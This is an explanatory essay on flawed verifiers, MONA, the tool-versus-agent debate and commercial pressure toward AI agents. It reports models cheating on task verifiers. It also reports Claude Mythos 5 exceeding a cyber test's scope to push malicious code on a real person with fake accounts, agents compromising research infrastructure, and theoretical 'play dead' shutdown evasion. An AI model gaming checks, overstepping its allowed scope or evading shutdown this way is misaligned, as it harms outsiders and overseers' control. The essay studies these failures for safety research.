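Outcome verifiers need different repairs because their mistakes are often bugs in code. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how common such bugs are. They asked three frontier models, which couldn't read the verifiers' code, to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal. The models found exploits in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. Agents that aren't asked to cheat may exploit far fewer tasks.

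Zeng and colleagues then tested an automatic repair process that begins by moving the verifier to a separate sandbox. The software copies across only the files that the task is supposed to produce, so an agent can't pass by editing the verifier. One model then looks for a way to cheat with the verifier's code in view, and another proposes a repair. The process accepts a repair only if it passes three checks:

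- A reviewer confirms that the repair hasn't weakened or changed the task.
- Known honest solutions still pass.
- A model that can't read the verifier's code can still solve the task.

The cycle repeats until the attacking model finds no further exploit or the budget runs out. One repaired task asked agents to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy program. At first, the software copied the agent's whole project folder, so an agent could replace the genuine tests with its own. The repaired version copied only the file that needed fixing and added tests that the agent couldn't change.

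GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Three stronger models then attacked them. The table gives success rates per attempt before and after the repairs.

| Model | Cheating, no access to the verifier's code | Cheating, with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
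| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

The repairs made cheating much harder while barely affecting honest work. The three checks seem important for protecting honest work, since Opus 5's honest success fell to 83.0% after a single round of repairs without them.

But many exploits remained, because Opus 5 still cheated successfully on most attempts when it could read the code. The study also made only a few attempts per task, which is a weak test of what a heavy search would find. Without the code, Opus 5 cheated successfully on 12.1% of attempts but found at least one exploit in 17.6% of tasks, and more attempts could only raise the second figure. A developer who plans to run thousands of attempts needs to attack the repaired verifier with a similar number of attempts.

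### Approving steps instead of scoring results

The remedies so far keep a score and try to limit the damage from its errors. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what the score covers. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for its immediate result and for everything that follows. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of whether the action looks useful for the future:

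- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + approval of the step

The overseer must judge an action without seeing its outcome. The agent can still make long plans, but training encourages only the steps that make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Under the MONA training method, the model was no longer rewarded for its choice of tests when the code later passed them. The MONA-trained model scored lower on the training reward but much higher on a separate set of good tests. MONA also prevented a model from hiding an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan decision, and stopped a simple simulated agent from blocking a camera to collect its reward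 twice. This kind of cheating could return when approval depended on outcomes.

Under MONA, a single action can still fool the overseer, and the agent still has an incentive to make its steps look good. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA only as a training method. A scaffold could use the same idea by having an overseer approve each proposed action before the software carries it out. But if the software generated 1,000 proposals per step and kept the one with the highest approval, it would favour whatever the overseer most overrated, so there would also need to be a limit on selection by approval score.

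MONA loses the most performance when the overseer can't judge a step. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a blunder, and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who shared their first judgement would have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lose good strategies like this as well as bad ones. In early 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

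Developers can try to make steps easier to judge, but this has drawbacks too. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. Rewarding only correct answers produced accurate solutions that people had trouble checking in a limited time. The researchers then trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model to write solutions the verifier would accept, some meant to be correct and others deliberately wrong. People became better at judging the solutions meant to be correct, but worse at spotting the deliberately wrong ones. The model also solved fewer problems than when trained for correctness alone. The training used problems with known answers, but developers won't have such answers for many of the steps that overseers find hardest to judge.

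## Is a searched predictor as dangerous as a model with goals of its own?

The limits on selection all address harm caused by the scorer's errors. Many people who worry about advanced AI are more concerned about a model with goals of its own, meaning one that would steer towards some result in many different situations, even where nobody asked for that result and no scorer rewards it. A model that only predicts text seems to avoid this problem, but people disagree about how much of that safety remains once software searches over its outputs.

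### A tool that searches

The argument goes back to 2012, when the charity evaluator GiveWell was assessing the Singularity Institute (now called MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent and ignoring the possibility of building it as a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

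Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate, from a fixed set of data, the action that would maximise some parameter. A tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can usually write the two steps separately, so they can leave out execution. Karnofsky adds that a tool may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong option first, but nothing would lead it to trick anyone, because neither step includes an instruction to influence what the user believes.

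This tool already searches over outcomes. Karnofsky sketched it as a loop that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, calculates how well that outcome serves the user's aim, and reports the highest-scoring action. Because it selects actions by scoring their predicted results, the tool is an outcome optimiser that lacks only the step of carrying out the action. The same is true of the wholesaler's simulator, which ranks its plan to leave out three distant customers first whether a person or a program reads the list.

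A person reviewing the plans at least has a chance to notice a bad one. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and proposes two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. Any reader would reject the first, but a delivery plan that leaves out three stops looks much like a good one.

Karnofsky later proposed a procedure for using such a tool. The program would compute a plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. Developers would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more of the process only after a long run of good results.

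Adjusting a program until its plan looks safe to a reader is also a search, in which the reader's judgement is the score. Suppose the reader approves every sound plan and one in ten harmful plans. If a tenth of the plans the reader sees are harmful, about 1% of the approved plans will be harmful. If nine tenths are harmful, perhaps because the request is very hard to meet honestly, about 47% of the approved plans will be harmful.

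### Explaining the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that the tool sounds simple only because its hardest parts have short names in English. The program must understand what the user wants, predict the world and explain its conclusions. It also can't check every possible action, so the plan it finds depends on both the score and which plans its search method reaches easily.

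Yudkowsky uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show why plans found by search are hard to explain. If it recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Developers could require plans that people understand, but the program might then have to choose explanations by their effect on the reader.

In one commenter's example of how aQA program could cause harm, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost. The program can give this answer without any hostile motive if its score counts accuracy and cost but not the patient's life.

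Karnofsky's procedure would avoid this failure, because it prints every plan in the same fixed way. Yudkowsky replied that the printing program would still need a way to select which effects to mention. Two plans might both get a grandmother out of a burning house, while only one saves her music collection. If the program isn't designed to treat the music as important, it may describe the plans identically, and a program that lists every consequence will never finish. Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software gives useful summaries of calculations nobody could follow. Yudkowsky doubted that this would extend to systems far more complex than a route planner.

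Language models have since made part of this problem easier. They can describe a plan in plain words, and their answers usually reflect that people value their music. But the explanation now comes from a model too, often one that developers trained on human approval, so it may be persuasive for reasons unrelated to the plan. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, training that made honest solutions easier to judge also made deliberately wrong ones harder to spot.

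### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) questions the separation between planning and acting. If someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control, the AI is itself one of those resources, and possibly the most effective. For almost any goal, the top-ranked plan could therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often that it in effect acts through them.

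Despite its title, the argument applies even if the tool wants nothing. It requires a scorer that evaluates plans involving the AI and predicts better results from them. If the wholesaler's best fixed schedule saves 8%, and letting the model redirect vans every hour saves 12%, an accurate simulator will rank the second plan higher, and this may even be good advice.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on, because that would break its instructions. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. That is correct, but users can limit the plan as well as the tool. The wholesaler could ask for a one-week schedule that needs no further decisions from software. This would rule out the hourly changes and lose the extra 4 percentage points, which competing firms may be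 reluctant to give up.

Another commenter complained that the argument relied on vague hypothetical systems and never defined the point at which a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong replied that the claim was certainly true in a toy example and that the question was how far the example generalised. A language model can recommend a larger role for itself because its possible outputs include computer programs and business plans, while a route planner that considers only roads can't.

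### The paperclip script

Veedrac takes up this possibility in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story about a text predictor whose developer has good reasons to think it harmless. The model has no memory between calls, no goals, and room in each call for only about ten seconds' worth of human thought. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short shell script, which is a list of commands for a computer:

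1. The script defines a command for calling the model and an opening for every prompt. The opening explains that the prompt is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the model can call itself.
2. The script asks the model for a list of ideas.
3. For each idea, it makes a separate call asking for code that would put the idea into practice.
4. It runs the code immediately, without checking it.

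A misspelled variable name in the script as printed would leave the idea out of the prompt in the third step. Veedrac also notes that the model had to guess the name of the command for calling itself.

The developer reads the script and decides not to run it, and Veedrac describes what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed, or ordered a lot of paperclips. But one call to the model might have returned a note that the pieces were badly coordinated, with a suggestion to keep track of the remaining time. Later calls might have added error handling, a shared database of results and a way to shut down less organised branches. The model would be no smarter than before, but the programs around it would have become a system that improves itself in order to get more paperclips.

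Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because this brings dangerous options within reach, and that agents are an effective way of using those options. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the model can recommend calling another one. This explanation differs slightly from blaming the search around a model. In the story, search happens during training and again in the programs that the script starts, but the script itself comes from a single answer.

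The script isn't yet an outcome optimiser, because it runs every idea without comparing them. Selection starts only when later programs record results and shut other branches down. Veedrac gives much less detail about that stage than about the script.

Errors could also stop the process, as Veedrac acknowledges. If the system needs 20 new parts and each works 90% of the time, all 20 will work only about 12% of the time. Veedrac answers that only one branch has to survive, and with 100 independent branches at least one almost certainly would. But these branches all come from the same model and may share its mistakes. The system also needs a scorer to recognise which branch is working.

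The story also assumes that a predictor would write the script. Millidge's account of amortised optimisation suggests that a predictor's answers should stay close to what people write, and few people would answer a question about paperclips with a program that calls a language model. Veedrac's model gives answers far better than the text it learned from, and there is little reason in the story to expect this from prediction alone. The assumption is easier to accept for current models, whose training data can include many records of agents at work. The developer's decision not to run the code is also a weaker safeguard now, since coding agents routinely run model-written commands.

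### Is a successful plan like a random one?

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger, argues more generally that the danger lies in the sequence of actions, and that talk of "agents" or self-awareness is a distraction. To support this, Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve an extremely ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. Shorter plans are more likely to be picked. Bensinger thinks that carrying out a plan picked this way would very probably kill everyone.

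*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* first argues that succeeding at a difficult task usually takes enough knowledge and technical ability to do many other dangerous things. It adds that plans are more likely to succeed if they gather resources and remove possible obstacles, and that people can be resources as well as obstacles. The argument seems plausible for goals at the edge of what is possible, although nobody can sample such plans to check. It is much less plausible for a goal like saving 5% on fuel.

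A language model doesn't draw plans at random. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 successful plans are deadly, and that the model is R times as likely to write a particular safe plan as a particular deadly one. The deadly share of its successful plans is then

999 / (999 + R)

A random draw corresponds to R = 1 and gives a share of 99.9%. The share falls to 50% if R is 1,000 and to 0.1% if R is a million. Over a plan of 1,000 tokens, a factor of a million requires an average difference of only 0.014 nats per token. Training on human writing could easily produce a much larger preference, because people rarely write plans that kill everyone.

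The type of search also matters. Software that draws complete plans and returns the first that would succeed leaves R unchanged, because its check doesn't distinguish safe successes from deadly ones. If success is extremely rare, this kind of search mostly returns nothing, since the n-fold limit applies to good plans too. A scorer that ranks successful plans by speed or certainty can favour the deadly ones and undo the model's preference for safe ones. A tree search that keeps whichever step gains the most resources can do the same.

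R could also shrink as goals become more ambitious. Human writing describes many safe ways to save fuel but no working method for copying a brain. A model's few successful plans for copying a brain would be unusual outputs, and it is hard to predict from the model's ordinary behaviour which of them it would be more likely to produce.

One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* preferred to talk about a random draw from all the simple network settings that fit the training data well. That describes how training might produce a model, whereas Bensinger's claim is about plans. We can't predict from either description which plans a particular language model will propose, but developers can measure that for ordinary tasks.

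### Searching for a plan that fools the judge

Alex Turner has criticised a common design in which one part of a system searches for plans that another part rates highly. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), he compares a child who cares about working hard and behaving well with one who cares about finding plans that his mother would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. The second child benefits from any mistake in her judgement, and the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find one that merely looks good to her.

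This is the familiar problem of selecting against an imperfect scorer, applied to whole plans. The first child also considers different plans, but he gains nothing by fooling himself about whether he is working hard.

Turner thinks a model with good goals of its own might be safer than a predictor under heavy search. This reverses the usual comparison, in which having no goals is the safe option. Developers would still have to find out whether the goals were good, and a scorer that exploits can fool would be a poor way to check. The danger of a searched predictor also depends on how strong the search is. Choosing among 16 ordinary plans may never expose a serious mistake in the scorer, as results with the better reward models showed.

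### Why a wrapped predictor might be safer

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that agents built from language models are a comparatively safe route to powerful AI because each model call does a task that people can understand, and the calls pass information to one another in readable text. In posts from the same year, Seth Herd similarly argued that people can read and change such an agent's goal, which is a sentence in a prompt, and can have another model or a person review a plan before the agent carries it out.

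Several features of a wrapped predictor support the case that it is less dangerous than a model with goals of its own. A weaker model inside a scaffold has to write down intermediate results that a stronger one could work out internally, so developers can see more of the process. The software can also cap the number of proposals. If it selects from n independent draws, any given output is at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw. A predictor may imitate a character with goals, but the software can start each call with a fresh prompt instead of maintaining that character throughout a long task.

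In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study mathematically whether an agent that allows people to shut it down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. They find that, under certain conditions, systems that come close to maximising a known reward will. The exception is when a small change creates a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. A near-optimal agent may then "play dead" in that state and never shut down.

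Gunter and colleagues instead treat a language model as a fixed function from text to probabilities, with no reward. These probabilities can change only so fast as the input changes, which limits how quickly the chance of shutdown can fall. The result covers models in a scaffold, because the text in memory counts as part of the input. It would be harder to apply if the software also picked the highest-scoring of many outputs, since a tiny change in two scores can then change which output it picks.

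Readable steps are also limited because they don't necessarily reveal why the system chose a plan. When the wholesaler's software draws 1,000 plans and returns the cheapest, the winning plan may describe a sensible route through 37 stops without mentioning the missing three, because the model didn't write it as a trick. The plan won because of its simulator score, and a reader would need to compare it with the rejected plans to see why it scored best. Developers can keep the records needed for this comparison, but someone has to check them.

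The written reasoning can also be wrong about what drives the model's behaviour. Developers increasingly train agents on the results of whole tasks, which can favour reasoning that finishes the task over reasoning that weighs the evidence fairly. A real incident in 2026 gave researchers a chance to study this.

### The same scaffold with different models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced models could do in a cyberattack. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it ran these tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run it went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press them to accept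 it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the full record with a summary. Just before the attack, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

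With about four of the 16 additions about harm, Mythos 5 mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. When a further section explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The instruction therefore reduced attacks far more than the information about harm, which had almost no effect. Mythos 5 was evidently not set on attacking regardless of instructions, but its behaviour didn't match the judgement of harm it gave when asked.

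Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked when they continued the task from a summary. When the researchers separately asked them about the same summary, those six said that an attack would do real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. If the researchers had only asked the models questions, they would have missed the attacks, much as single attempts didn't reveal the false checklist entries that appeared in a loop.

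The team also built 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models in them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
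| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The type of task and the surrounding software were the same for every model, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, and might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

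The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently in a situation it took to be real.

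Reading the models' reasoning gave only partial warning. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the owner was an AI from a file that showed only that an AI coding assistant had been used. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue.

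Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motivation was probably to complete the assigned task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect. If they are right, the behaviour falls between the two sides of the debate, because Mythos 5 had no secret aim of its own but also wasn't a neutral generator whose outputs became harmful only because software selected them. Training may have given it a strong tendency to finish tasks, and the agent loop then let it act on that tendency. None of the eight models was a plain predictor, so the results don't show how one would have behaved in the same loop.

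### Experiments that would separate the two views

Snell and colleagues varied the search around a model that was close to a plain predictor, while the UK institute varied the model inside one kind of scaffold. An experiment that varied both would be more informative. Researchers could compare versions of one model from several stages of training, such as after text prediction, after training on records of agents, and after reinforcement learning. They could put each version in the same scaffold with the same flawed scorer, and change one thing at a time.

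| Change | If search is the main cause of harm | If the model's own goals are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Draw more outputs | Harm starts low and rises with the number of draws | Harm is already common with one draw |
| Replace the scores with random numbers | Harm falls to the single-draw rate | The single-draw rate is itself high |
| Repair a flaw and describe the new check in the prompt | The model mostly writes plans that pass honestly | The model turns to another flaw |
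| Indicate that nobody will check the result | Little change | Harm increases |

The first two changes alone can't settle the question. Suppose one in 10,000 draws from a predictor is the plan that abandons customers, compared with one in 100 from a version trained with reinforcement learning. If the simulator always ranks that plan first, best-of-1,000 with the predictor and best-of-10 with the other version both return it nearly 10% of the time. The second version's higher single-draw rate might reflect a goal or a habit from training against a similar simulator.

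The last two changes are better tests because they show whether the model adapts to keep reaching the same result. A habit of leaving out distant stops should fade when the model is told in the prompt that the simulator now counts missed deliveries. A model whose goal is a low recorded cost would look for something else the simulator omits, such as overtime or damage to the vans. Concealment would be further evidence of a goal. In separate incidents during cyber tests, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions.

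Researchers would need to repeat these tests with many different prompts, because a predictor can imitate a person with goals when the prompt suggests one. If the behaviour disappears when the prompt describes a different character or task, imitation is the better explanation. Researchers would also need scenarios that models don't recognise as tests, and the UK results suggest such scenarios are becoming harder to build.

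## Do commercial incentives turn tools into agents?

Software that ranks delivery plans can show the best one to a dispatcher or send it straight to the drivers. Sending it takes only a little more code and saves the dispatcher's time. Tools in Karnofsky's sense, which display an answer and stop, will stay common only if buyers prefer them to software that acts on its answer.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives two reasons to doubt that tool AIs will remain tools. The economic reason is that a person who has to approve each action is slow and expensive. The other is that systems which choose their own actions get better at learning and reasoning, so even buyers who only want answers will end up with agents.

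### The slowest step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and software does the rest s times faster than before, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The result can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

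Suppose the wholesaler's software needs 30 minutes to produce a plan, and the dispatcher needs another 30 to check it.

| Software gets faster by | Planning time | Total time with the check | Overall speed-up | Further speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 30 min | 60 min | 1.0 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 15 min | 45 min | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 3 min | 33 min | 1.8 times | 11 times |
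| 100 times | 18 sec | 30.3 min | 1.98 times | 101 times |

The last column matters most because each improvement in the software makes the dispatcher a bigger obstacle. Gwern thinks buyers will eventually accept a system that is worse in other respects if it doesn't have to wait for a person.

Agents are getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a person took ten minutes to check each result, checking would have grown from 12% to 20% of the total time.

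But Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes from start to finish. A half-hour wait loses a trading firm the trade but barely affects a wholesaler that needs one plan a week. Jobs can also run in parallel. One dispatcher can check 16 plans in an eight-hour day, and two can check 32. For much office work, the cost of the checker's time probably matters more than the delay.

### When a check is worth its cost

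Let p be the chance that a plan contains a serious mistake, r the share of those mistakes that the dispatcher catches, and L the loss from each one. Leaving delay aside, the check pays for itself if

p × r × L > cost of the check

Suppose the check costs £15, one plan in 200 is seriously wrong, and the dispatcher catches 80% of the bad ones. If a bad plan loses £2,000, the check saves £8 on average and isn't worth doing. If it loses £20,000, the check saves £80 and the wholesaler should keep it. If the software then improves until only one plan in 2,000 is seriously wrong, the saving falls back to £8 and the wholesaler drops the check for a reason unrelated to speed.

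The dispatcher may also get worse at checking. Gwern compares such people to drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the ability to correct it. He also describes "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among moves suggested by several programs. From around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

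Liability matters because the wholesaler counts only the losses it has to pay for. If the abandoned customers bear nine tenths of the £20,000, the check saves the wholesaler £8 instead of £80. A court that made the wholesaler pay in full would make the check worthwhile again. A law could also require the check, but somebody would have to enforce it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption in some fields, but expects the pressure to remain.

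OpenAI had to make this trade-off in 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% within a week. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of that drop.

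A bad enough incident can therefore outweigh the commercial incentive for a while, though most of the restricted computing power was soon used for other work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also wanted mandatory safety rules.

### Choosing actions in order to learn

Gwern's other argument starts from the observation that some data are far more informative than others. Suppose the wholesaler wants to know, to within a thousandth of the working day, the latest time a van can leave and still miss the rush hour. If past vans left at random times, it would take on the order of 1,000 records to learn this. A system that chooses the departure times can start in the middle of the day and halve the remaining range with every trial, so it needs only about ten trials.

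Gwern cites general results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). He finds the same advantage at many levels. Neural networks work better when they can concentrate on part of an input or spend longer on hard problems. Training goes faster when the system selects its own examples. A robot arm will learn to grip objects if it tests its best attempt and adjusts, but may never do so by moving at random. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and went from professional strength to superhuman only by playing against itself.

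The word "action" covers very different things in these examples. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph has no noticeable outside effect, and AlphaGo's practice games changed only a simulated board. Developers can use all of these methods to build a route planner that still only prints routes. The argument supports training by trial and error much more strongly than letting the finished product act. The argument is stronger where the information exists only in the real world, as with the robot's grip or the wholesaler's actual fuel bills.

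Google Maps differs from a van that drives itself because a driver can ignore a bad route. That difference remains even if, as Gwern would reply, there is no clean boundary between a program and its surroundings. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that its answers change the traffic. If everyone takes the route that looks quickest, they can all end up with slower trips. Gwern's point is fair for tools with millions of users, and it is a reason to test what happens when everybody takes a tool's advice.

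### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only report. It therefore does as well as the tool when acting doesn't help, and better when it does.

If T is the set of reports a tool could make and A is the set of further actions open to an agent, the proof amounts to

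best value in (T and A together) ≥ best value in T

Adding options can't make the best available option worse, but a real system chooses by estimated value, and more options mean more chances to overestimate one. Suppose a system knows that a printed plan is worth exactly 10, and it also has 100 possible actions, all worth 0, whose estimated values are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. Each action has a 2.3% chance of looking better than the plan, and at least one looks better 90% of the time. A system that picks the highest estimate therefore gets an average value of about 1, while a tool that can only print the plan gets 10.

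This would not happen under Gwern's assumption that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and operates long enough for the gains from experimenting to make up for the losses. An agent that had learned how rarely its actions succeed would discount its estimates and usually print the plan. To learn this, however, it has to try some actions, and the wholesaler may not win back three customers it lost to an experiment. A simulator would let the agent experiment without losing real customers, but simulators have errors too.

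The proof holds for an ideal agent, but current agents have not reliably learned when to stop. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Claude Mythos 5 could have ended its task but attacked an outsider's software project instead. A buyer who chooses a real agent therefore also has to pay for safeguards that a tool that only prints a list doesn't need.

### Specialised predictors and bounded services

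The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't argue that a person must always stay in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. In his view, the most effective way to turn computing power into ability is to train a very large model, which he calls an "intelligence forklift", to predict fixed data. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation for systems like GPT-3.5 went into this model, with a light adapter on top to make a chatbot. Agents would then be one specialised use of large predictors that have no agency of their own.

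Barak may be right about the computation, but that would not weaken the economic argument. A forklift driver supplies almost none of the lifting power but decides where the load goes. Similarly, a small agent that can ask a large predictor for forecasts and plans gets most of the benefit of the predictor's training, and the combined system acts as an agent. Barak's figure also describes an early chatbot, whereas Reid and colleagues attribute much of the ability of today's agents to reinforcement learning.

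Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenges the economic argument for agents. Gwern lists it as the case that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would help develop new services. Together they could do anything a single general agent could, so nobody would need to build a system that pursues one broad goal for years.

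Many of Drexler's services would count as agents here, since software that books one delivery carries out an action. They differ from other agents in how far a single assignment extends, and the evidence so far tends to support him on this point. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* places most current software engineering at the level where a person hands over a bounded task with a clear definition of "done". The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes the same division in scientific programming, where people set the goals, success criteria and tests, and agents wrote the code.

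But those boundaries come from the assignment, not the model. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for online forms, customer records, calendars, data analysis and website building. A customer can give the same model a broader goal just by writing a different prompt.

### What buyers gain from a scaffold

A company can turn a tool into an agent without training a new model. Koh and colleagues added tree search to a web agent that used GPT-4o, and its success on image-based tasks rose by about two fifths with the model unchanged. In 2026, OpenAI reported that two settings in its programming interface had improved GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. The settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long record when it ran out of room.

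Comparisons over time usually mix the effects of better models and better scaffolds. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the rise came from each.

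### Evidence that agents sell

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, forum users revisited the 2012 debate 11 years later. One credited Karnofsky with foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that ChatGPT usually followed instructions with common sense, unlike the disastrously literal agents in older thought experiments. A commercial push towards agency could therefore still produce agents that behave better than people had feared.

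By 2025 the large developers were openly advertising agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which If Anyone Builds It published online alongside a book, gives several examples. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its developer conference around the age of AI agents, and Google announced an agent that could learn a task from one demonstration. Companies advertise many products that few people end up using, so these announcements are better evidence of what developers hoped to sell than of demand.

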